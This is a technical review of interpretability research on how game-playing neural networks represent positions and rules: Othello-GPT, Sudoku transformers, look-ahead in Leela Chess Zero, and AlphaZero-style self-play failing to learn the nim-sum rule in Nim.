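Besides tracking the board, the network must work out which moves are legal. Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that it does this with many narrow heuristics rather than one general procedure. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summarise two of the post's findings in *From States to Dynamics*. A neuron in an early layer responds after a capturing move and updates the network's record of the flipped discs, and support for legal moves builds gradually from layer to layer.

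One of Nanda's neurons is a narrow device that seems to detect only one capture, in one direction from one square. It appears to respond when C0 is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine" (this numbering starts at 0). C0 is then a legal move because it captures the disc on D1 along a diagonal.

How much this counts against the network depends on how complete its collection is. A capture needs an empty square, a straight line of enemy discs and a friendly disc at the far end, and an Othello board has only 960 such patterns. Othello-GPT has 16,384 neurons of the relevant kind, so it has room for all of them. A network that detected all 960 on an accurately tracked board would identify the legal moves in every position, including ones nobody had ever played. The tic-tac-toe table, by contrast, needs an entry for each whole position.

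Even a complete collection would resemble the table in that changing one rule would require many separate edits. If a new rule banned diagonal captures, a programmer could update an ordinary Othello program by deleting the diagonal directions from a short list, but would have to find and disable hundreds of detectors in the network.

The network apparently uses quick cues as well as the tracked board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which the whole board could be read correctly with the first in which the legal moves were right. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so cruder cues may be enough. But editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed the predictions as expected, reducing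 errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### The same board by two routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging a model by whether its next move is legal. A model that identified exactly the legal moves after every possible list of moves would have recovered the game's rules, but one that is almost always right may have recovered very little of them.

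Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks any column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only longer sequences of moves reveal that it ignores the board. Suppose there are six rows, and board A has three discs in column 1 and two in column 2, while board B has two in column 1 and three in column 2. Any next move is legal on both boards, but only board B has room for four more discs in column 1.

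The researchers built two tests from this idea. They counted a model as accepting a continuation if it gave every move in the continuation a probability of at least 1%.

- Compression takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 in Othello. White's legal replies are C4 and E6 after both. A model that accepts E6 after one list and rejects it after the other fails. The score is the share of cases in which the researchers find no such difference.
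- Distinction takes lists that lead to different boards and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after only the right one. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real.

In the Connect Four example, the program that ignores the board has perfect compression because it treats all lists alike, but its recall is zero.

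Vafa and colleagues also tested detours. They let a model play out Othello games, sometimes replaced its move with another legal one, and counted the games in which it never attempted an illegal move. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' original figures.

| Measure | Championship version | Random-play version |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
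| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

The version of Othello-GPT behind the best-known results passes the tests nearly perfectly, although people often cite this work as evidence against Othello-GPT's world model. The failures came from the championship version. Vafa and colleagues write that the two versions perform similarly on the older measures, which is hard to reconcile with the first two rows of the table.

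The compression score of zero is also a harsh measure of the championship version. Human players' next moves may depend on how they reached a position, since different players favour different openings. A model may therefore predict human moves better if it treats two lists of moves differently even when they lead to the same board. The test boards also came from random games, which are unlike the games the championship version was trained on. Its failure on the detours is harder to excuse, because anyone who knows the rules can continue legally after a strange move, and it mostly could not.

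The two versions had the same design, so the difference must come from their training. The random-play version was trained on nearly 200 times as many games, and those games covered far more kinds of position. Nobody has separated the effects of quantity and variety in this case. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with taxi routes in Manhattan, where a model trained on random walks handled detours much better than models trained on shortest paths.

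### What carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a trained model relies on when it learns something new. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines the model's outputs rather than its internal activity. They assigned every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They then trained the model further on 100 lists of moves with the labels of the resulting boards, and checked which labels it gave to other lists. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

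If the model's learning is based on the board, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label every time, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. This gives two scores:

R = how often the labels agree when the boards are the same

D = 1 − how often the labels agree when the boards differ.

The researchers rescale both R and D so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on random Othello games scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 on R and 0.84 on D. In four other types of network, Othello training raised R but lowered D.

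Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, so they split pairs of different boards by whether both boards allowed the same moves. The transformer's D was 0.46 when the moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other networks also had a lower D when the moves were the same. When the team trained networks to write out the whole board, the networks' boards were sometimes wrong but still frequently implied the correct legal moves.

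This is reasonable evidence that the model leans towards legal moves, which its original training rewarded. It is weaker evidence that the model does not represent the board. The test used only the first ten moves of a game, and boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could by itself make their labels agree.

The same paper also reports results that suggest the opposite. The researchers trained the networks on new tasks that depend on the board, such as reporting which colour has more discs. The transformer reached 95.6% accuracy with earlier Othello training and 75.4% without it. So it carried over information about the discs, even though a small set of random labels did not reveal this.

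### Other networks and other rules

Most of these results concern small networks built for the purpose. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models trained on Othello, among them GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the results worse.

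Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a mapping to align one model's internal activity with another's. After alignment, the similarity was between about 69% and 97%, depending on the pair and the method. They regard this as stronger support for a learned board than the earlier probes. But they compared the models only with each other, not with the true board, so models that shared the same shortcuts would also align. The compared models had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage those trained on random play still made illegal predictions at least 23% of the time. The experiment shows that legal prediction does not depend on one network design, but it gives less evidence of a learned board than Yuan and Søgaard suggest.

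Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules themselves. They trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a captured line change colour.
- In DelFlank, the starting discs are spread out, a player may move next to any friendly disc, and captured discs leave the board.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

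The models predicted moves in both of their games almost as well as possible, without keeping a separate board for each. When the researchers trained a linear probe on one game and used its directions to edit discs in the other, the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with a probe trained on that second game. With Iago, the two games' codes looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. After a single rotation the similarity was 0.98, against 0.68 for random codes given the same treatment, which shows that the network had learned the same structure under two sets of names.

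Games with different rules can begin with the same list of moves but require different predictions for the next move. Suppose that, after some list, the game is equally likely to be ordinary Othello, with four legal moves, or a variant, with five. The best prediction gives a move legal in both games a probability of ½ × ¼ + ½ × ⅕ = 0.225, and a move legal only in ordinary Othello a probability of ½ × ¼ = 0.125.

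Chawla and colleagues found that the network handles such conflicts in a limited part of its middle layers, which carries information about which game is being played. Changing the activity there could switch which rules the network applied to an ambiguous list of moves. A comparable control change had no such effect.

This is closer to an explicit representation of rules than anything in the original Othello-GPT, because one internal item determines which set of rules the network's predictions follow. But that item only selects between sets of rules the network has already learned from millions of games, whereas a general game player can read a third set from a page of text.

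### Three ways to break the rules

The network might also represent which moves are legal separately from the board. Cao and colleagues looked for such a representation in the random-play version by inserting three kinds of illegal moves into games: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it captures nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

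Linear probes on the sixth of the eight layers distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate at recognising moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because a person would find that violation the easiest to spot.

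The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next:

d = ‖z(now) − z(one move earlier)‖,

where z is the list of numbers that describes the activity. It compares each shift with the usual one at that point in a game, then looks for a change between the four steps before a move and the four after it. Unusually small shifts suggest a violation.

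The detector scored about 0.68, which is the chance that it ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The team then tried eight methods of translating the activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and the best method raised the score to about 0.75. Neither score is high enough to detect illegal moves reliably. At the threshold the researchers chose, the simpler detector also flagged 37% of legal moves.

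Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the network uses any of these signals to choose moves. Illegal moves never occurred in training, so a simpler possible explanation for the detector is that the network reacts differently to anything unfamiliar. Researchers could test this by changing the activity that goes with, say, a failure to capture, and checking whether the network then starts to predict moves that capture nothing but still avoids occupied squares.

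### Sudoku: features that follow the constraints

In Othello, the network's features correspond to squares, the same units people use to describe the board. A Sudoku experiment suggests that a network's features need not match people's descriptions in this way. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It then completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

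Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached at most about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or three-by-three box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. The rules of Sudoku depend on this second kind of information, since a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box.

Probes that predicted which digits could still go in each cell were also perfectly accurate. But the directions they found overlapped whenever two cells shared a row, column or box, which suggests that the network computes a cell's options from facts about its row, column and box.

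To test whether the network used these facts, the researchers took 300 cases in which its first choice was to put a certain digit in a certain cell. They edited its activity as if that digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. After the edit, the network chose something else in 99% of the cases.

The network may still have had access to the cell contents despite their low score, because Kniazev and Fijalkow probed its activity at the end of the list of clues, and a transformer can still look back at the clues themselves. But the result shows that searching for the board as people see it can miss the features that matter. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are a milder example of this. In both games, the network stored what it needed to predict the next move, which also fits the bias towards legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found.

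### No reason to win

Nothing in the random-play version's training concerned winning. If Othello were instead won by the player with fewer discs, the 20 million random games would be the same, so no network could learn from them which goal is the real one.

The task of reporting which colour has more discs showed that the network can supply information about who is ahead. But its training did not reward using that information to predict moves. The network represents the state of the board well and predicts legal moves almost perfectly, but it does not have the goal of winning.

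The championship version had more evidence about the goal of the game, because most of the human players it learned from were trying to win. Li and colleagues edited each disc in turn and measured how much this changed the network's top prediction. In the random-play version, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship version, many others mattered too, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position. But this version was trained to predict the loser's moves as much as the winner's. It could learn the habits of people who wanted to win without representing their goal, and none of these experiments tested whether it represented that goal.

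## Leela Chess Zero: looking ahead to the opponent's reply

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero. Unlike the version of Othello-GPT trained on random play, it learns from games that both sides try to win. In matches it uses tree search, but its policy network can also play alone by processing the current position once and giving a probability for every legal move. A bot that plays this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs. People who play that well consider a move, the opponent's reply and what they would do next. Researchers have investigated whether the network does something similar internally.

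Leela is given two things that Othello-GPT had to learn. Its input shows the whole board and labels each piece as the player's own or the opponent's, and its last step removes illegal moves. The open questions are whether Leela represents future moves and whether those include the opponent's.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero and Hex

The first studies of such networks looked for concepts that people use to describe a position. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for a wide range of human concepts on every part of its network, at many points during training. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal activity than from its input, so the network was computing something related to them. The researchers also used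 the concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important only later.

McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes show correlation, not causation. The probes could also find only concepts that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

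King safety and mobility describe the present position, whereas the bridge, a simple concept in the board game Hex, involves the opponent's next move. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. A bridge is a pair of one player's pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If White fills one cell in Black's bridge, Black can fill the other, so White can't break the connection.

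Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program that played Hex on a nine-by-nine board. For each of nine concepts, they trained probes on 2,500 boards and compared them with probes trained on scrambled boards, where the patterns meant nothing. They also built 100 boards per concept to test the program's behaviour. In the bridge test, White plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black loses unless it answers in the other.

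The probes detected the concepts, and by the end of training the program could use all the connecting patterns, such as the bridge, to win. Tree search passed the behavioural tests earlier in training than the policy network did alone, which suggests that the network learned the concepts from the search. But Lovering and colleagues did not check whether errors in the internal representation led to errors in play. They also acknowledge that a simpler rule, interrupting any chain the opponent is about to finish, fits all the connecting tests. The bridge test starts after White has moved, so the program could pass it with a stored response, without anticipating anything.

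### A knight sacrifice on g6

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether Leela looks ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with only one winning move. They discarded any that a much smaller network could solve, to exclude puzzles solvable from surface features. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles where the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left 22,500, or 2.5%.

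In one of these puzzles, Black's king is on h8, and White first moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h column. White follows up by moving a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

The researchers also needed a slightly altered copy of each position. A program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn. It looked for one that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network, since such a change probably matters for reasons that only appear later in the line. In the example, the altered square is h6, where a piece would block the rook on h4 from reaching the king and prevent the mate.

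### Three lines of evidence

Leela's network has 15 layers, and each layer produces a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In activation patching, researchers run the network on both positions, copy one square's numbers in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and let the original run continue. They then measure how far this lowers the log odds of the winning move:

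effect = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)),

where p is the move's probability without the swap and q its probability with it.

In the example, swapping h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, since the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, the most important square is g6, because the network computes a move's probability only from the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. In the middle layers, however, the most important square is h4. Its contents are the same in both positions, and the knight's move doesn't touch it. It matters only because the rook will go there two moves later.

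The same was true across the puzzles. In layer 10, swapping the follow-up's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues chose it from 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the target squares of the first move and the follow-up.

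To affect the knight's move, the information on h4 has to reach g6. Leela has 360 attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head, L12H12, has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. It often carries information from the follow-up's target square to the first move's target square. Cutting only the connection that carries this information lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

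Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. The researchers tested this in puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up. They blocked the information these heads moved from the follow-up's target square to other squares, but only in heads for the type of piece that would move there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect.

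The third line of evidence is a probe for the follow-up itself. In the example, it starts from g6 and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6)) + c,

where h(y) is the list of numbers for square y, and training sets U, V and c. The highest score should go to h4. A second probe of the same form starts from h4 and looks for the square the rook comes from, d4. After layer 12, the first probe picked the right square in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

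Leela's value network shares these layers with the policy network. Jenner and colleagues report in the conference version of the paper that the same interventions also lower Leela's estimate of the player's chance of winning.

### The opponent's reply is harder to find

All of this evidence concerns the player's own moves. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing a sacrificed piece, so the reply lands on the same square as the first move and swapping that square can't separate the two moves. In the other puzzles, swapping the reply's square had no comparable effect. The rest of the evidence was also weaker in those puzzles, where cutting the one L12H12 connection had less effect than cutting all the others.

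Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for the network to need much information about it. Or removing that information may not lower the network's rating of the first move. The best reply is the one that most reduces the first move's value, so a network without information about that reply should rate the first move at least as highly as before. In a forum post with the same title, Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to focus on the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not study it systematically.

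The knight sacrifice would be poor evidence that the network models an opponent, even if the network clearly represented Black's reply. Black has only one legal reply, so the network could derive it from the rules of chess alone, without assuming anything about what Black wants.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to lines of five and seven moves, counting both players' moves. The fifth move usually had a noticeable effect on the first. The seventh had a small effect and seems to be near the network's limit.

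The size of the effect depended on how the moves fitted together. The letters in the table stand for target squares.

| Player's move, reply, player's next move | Effect of swapping the last square |
|---|---|
| To A, capture on A, to C | Strong |
| To A, to B, to C | Moderate |
| To A, to C, capture on C | Weak |

This order held for the third and fifth moves and partly for the seventh. In three-move puzzles, L12H12 had a large effect only in the first of these patterns, the pattern of the knight sacrifice. In the other two, no single head stood out. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more when it didn't.

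A general look-ahead procedure would have no obvious reason to work better for sacrifices than for recaptures, so this difference is some evidence against one. But L12H12 responds to the same pattern whether it occurs early or late in a line, so the network apparently has not learned a separate mechanism for each number of moves ahead.

Cruz found more evidence than the earlier study that the network represents the opponent's replies. Probes could locate the squares of these replies with high accuracy, although the opponent's second reply was harder to predict than the player's own move after it. But when no other move shared a reply's square, swapping that square never had a large direct effect. So the network encodes the replies, but these experiments do not show that it uses them.

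Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles, selected from about four million, in which the network gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and was fairly sure how both lines would continue. Swapping the follow-up's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compared them. The effects were smaller than for single lines, and the main results came from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

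### Right moves that the last layers discard

The network may not play a winning line even when it represents one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

The signs of look-ahead were still present in the puzzles that Leela failed to solve. Probes found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved, and cutting the L12H12 connection again had a large effect in more than 10% of cases. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captured nor gave check.

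Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had a general preference for safe play. They used the chess program Stockfish's formula for scoring the opponent's threats to calculate a change to Leela's internal activity that would make its moves do less to reduce those threats. Making this change in layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

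Leela's training does not favor this caution in these positions. Its policy network learns to match the results of tree search, and in these puzzles the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. The caution is more probably a habit that works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. This suggests that Leela's choice depends partly on a broad sensitivity to the opponent's threats, since a player who had worked out that every reply loses would have no reason to worry about the opponent's other threats.

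### A rook that cannot reach h7

The most direct evidence about the opponent's reply comes from a newer Leela network, BT4. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the network's activity into many features and changed them individually. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Black has a rook in the same row, on f7, but Black's own knight on g7 blocks it.

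One of the features marks squares that an opposing rook protects along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook could recapture there, the probability of the queen's move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. So the network uses information about whether Black can take the queen. This is only one position, though, and the feature reflects how rooks move. The result does not show that the network represents Black as choosing between replies.

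Before the change, BT4 gave the checkmate a probability of less than 29%, slightly below that of a pawn capture, even though a program that looked just one move ahead would find the mate. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Lin, Jin and colleagues attribute the low initial probability to an overvaluation of defence, which fits what Sandmann and colleagues found in the older network.

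### Best replies or long patterns

These results fit two accounts of what Leela's network does. It may represent a move, the opponent's best reply, and its own answer to that reply, or it may have learned patterns that span several moves. A commenter on Jenner's forum post argued for patterns, using the same knight sacrifice as an example. The network could learn that a knight move to g6 is good when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h column. With more training it could learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4, so swapping h4 would damage the pattern just as it would damage look-ahead.

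Jenner replied that the two accounts lie on a spectrum. A network might learn the sacrifice for those exact squares, for any corner of the board, or for any piece that can be captured on g6, and each of these is closer to a general method than the last. Jenner places Leela in the middle, because the same attention heads work across a broad range of positions. This seems right for the player's own moves. The network has reusable parts for how pieces move and which squares will matter later, but it combines them better in some kinds of tactics than in others. Cruz, too, could not determine whether the behaviour was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

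The evidence that Leela represents its opponent's best reply is weaker. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with predictable replies, which made the player's future moves easier to find, but we can learn little from these puzzles about how the network treats an opponent with more than one reasonable reply. Even a network that always represented the best reply would have no model of how a particular opponent plays, and such a model can matter in poker.

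The commenter proposed an experiment to distinguish between the accounts. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but would leave one type of tactic out of the checkmate training. A network that looks ahead could still recognise these checkmates by following its own moves to the end. Jenner expected a network to pass whether or not it looked ahead if the missing tactic was narrow, because both tasks would use the same internal layers.

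A more direct test of whether the network considers the opponent's reply would be to leave one kind of reply out of its training. Researchers could remove every position where a bishop can block a rook's checkmate, keeping other blocks and other bishop moves, and then show the trained network the knight sacrifice with a black bishop on d2. A network that works through Black's replies could combine what it had learned about bishops and about blocking, and reject the sacrifice. A network that relies on the pattern should play the knight to g6, because it would never have seen this exception. If the network passed, the researchers could remove the information that the bishop reaches h6 and check whether the network then preferred the sacrifice. None of these studies includes such a test. Cruz suggests a related one, changing the rules of chess slightly to see whether the look-ahead still works.

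A positive result would cover only part of Leela's play. Jenner writes that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. A positive result also would not show that the network represents winning as its goal. Jenner thinks Leela could search through possible lines without explicitly representing that goal, and doubts that the experiments could distinguish a network that is trying to win from one with another aim that usually leads to winning.

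## Nim: a simple winning rule that self-play fails to learn

Nobody knows a short rule for perfect chess, so the experiments on Leela could not test whether its network had found one. Nim has a short rule for perfect play, which a person can learn in a few minutes. Two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

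The mathematician Charles Bouton published the winning rule in 1901. To apply it, write the size of each heap in binary and add up the columns without carrying, so that two 1s make 0. The result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

```
3 = 011
4 = 100
5 = 101
    ---
    010 = 2
```

If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making the nim-sum zero. Here the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5.

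The rule works because each move changes only one heap. Any move from a nim-sum of zero therefore makes it nonzero, and from any nonzero nim-sum some move makes it zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always leaves zero will take the last counter.

Nim is an impartial game because both players have the same moves in any position, unlike in chess, where each player has their own pieces. The Sprague–Grundy theorem, from the 1930s, shows that every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins behaves like a single heap in Nim.

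### Why examples teach so little

Suppose each heap holds at most seven counters, and someone covers one heap, which is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 7. Whatever the other heaps hold, exactly one of those eight sizes makes the nim-sum zero. The visible heaps therefore give no information about who is winning. In chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess by counting the pieces.

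This is a problem for neural networks because they learn through small improvements. In the simplest form of Nim, every heap has one counter, and the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd. Deciding whether a number of items is odd or even is called the parity problem:

parity = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2,

where each x is 1 if the heap is there and 0 if it is gone. With ten heaps, a network that counted nine correctly and ignored the tenth would be right in exactly half of all positions, the same as if it had guessed. Training would not reward it for getting most of the way.

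Self-play also produces wrong labels. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, point out that an AlphaZero-style program labels every position by who went on to win the game. If a beginner facing 1, 4 and 5 wins because the opponent blunders, the program records a lost position as a win. This happens often early in training, when both sides play almost at random. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing on parity problems of moderate length.

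### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built their own AlphaZero-style program for Nim. Its policy and value networks shared one recurrent layer of 128 units, which received the board as a string with a 1 for each counter still there, a 0 for each one taken and a −1 between heaps. The search ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, depending on board size. Because the nim-sum gives the right answer for every position, the researchers could check the networks' outputs exactly.

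| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Positions the player to move can win | Value network's accuracy | Policy network's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% | About 90% | Much better than random |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | 92.5% | Just over 60% | Smaller advantage |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 93.6% | About 50% | Close to random |

The third column follows from the nim-sum and affects how to interpret the fourth. Zhou and Riis compare the value network with a coin toss, but always predicting a win for the player to move would score 90% on five heaps. The value network's 90% is therefore weak evidence that it had learned much about the nim-sum. On seven heaps, it was far less accurate than always predicting a win would be.

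From the five-heap start, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the nine, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated taking eight as losing. Even so, the search tried the winning move only about once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. Only 2,880 different positions can follow from this one, so an ordinary program that worked out each of them once would have solved it almost immediately.

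From the seven-heap start, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value network rated every result as roughly even. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the three winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the search's attention, less than an equal share. (Zhou and Riis misidentify the third, which is to take three from the heap of nine.)

### Is self-play or the network to blame?

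Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with two lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the rest of the training on the five-heap board the same. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. Self-play and search had therefore produced good enough training data for this board, but the network had failed to make full use of it. The tables did not learn the nim-sum either. They only stored an answer for each position, which would be impractical on a much larger board. The researchers did not repeat this control on seven heaps.

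In a second control, one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves. The networks learned this within ten rounds of training, which shows that the program and its input format worked. The result is weaker evidence that parity caused the original failure, because taking one counter at a time is a much simpler strategy in every respect.

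The failure might still be due to the small recurrent network or the way it read the board. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that their network was sensitive to the order of the heaps, which makes no difference in Nim, and that they did not try many other designs. *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) partly addresses this concern by testing a different kind of network under much easier conditions. The board had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, the input gave the heap sizes in binary, and the network trained on the correct moves for a large set of positions instead of learning from self-play. It still chose a winning move only about 8% of the time, close to chance.

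A second network of the same design also saw the previous position and eventually reached more than 99.99%. It could succeed without working out the whole nim-sum. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. In binary, this changes the first two digits, from 101 to 011. The player can cancel the change by changing the same two digits of another heap, turning 4 (100) into 2 (010). That leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose nim-sum is zero.

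For a while, this network stayed at about 54%. Riis explains that it had found a shortcut. The last digit of the nim-sum was 1 in about 53.5% of the examples, so the network could do this well by assuming it was always 1. The method it learned later also works in fewer positions than the nim-sum does, because cancelling the opponent's change helps only if the earlier position had a nim-sum of zero, as it did in all the training examples. This may be why the networks given two positions won only 59.6% of games against those given one when play started from random positions without search, although the tournament also included versions from early in training.

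Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision cannot play Nim perfectly from the current position alone as the board grows without limit. This result does not explain the failure on seven heaps, because a network can represent the rule on a small board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with only 4,323 parameters, whose weights were set directly from the rule, without training. It was correct on all 512 positions with three heaps of up to seven counters. At that size, at least, the difficulty is in learning the rule from examples. A larger network with more training might still learn it on seven heaps.

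### A chess position that imitates Nim

Zhou and Riis also composed a chess position for Leela. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move first loses. The pawns on the left imitate a version of Nim with heaps of three and two, in which a player may take only one or two counters. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and gave 50.4% to moving a pawn from a2 to a4, which loses.

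The search corrected the mistake after examining only a few positions, because Leela's value network had evaluated both moves correctly. It gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the right move and 18.4% after the wrong one. Only the policy network was wrong here, and one composed position is little evidence for Zhou and Riis's conclusion that Leela generally has trouble evaluating positions of this kind.

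Search does not always correct the policy network's mistakes. In a game against Stockfish, Leela reached a position with a forced checkmate in five moves. Its policy network rated a different first move more highly, and the search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. This mistake had no obvious connection with parity.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in every legal position.

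Their example is a board with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. Every later move takes a single counter, so the player can't go wrong, and one memorised move is enough to be a champion. An expert also has to handle positions in which both players have left the heap of two alone. The right move is to take one counter from that heap if 63 heaps of one remain and both counters if 64 remain, so the expert has to know the parity of the heaps of one, meaning whether their number is odd or even.

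The agents' ratings rose during training, although on seven heaps they levelled off after about 420 rounds. These ratings came from games against earlier versions of the same agent, and an agent can beat all its predecessors and still lose to a player who knows the nim-sum. Zhou and Riis nevertheless treat the ratings as a measure of champion mastery. The seven-heap agent could not identify a winning first move, so it was not a champion by their definition.

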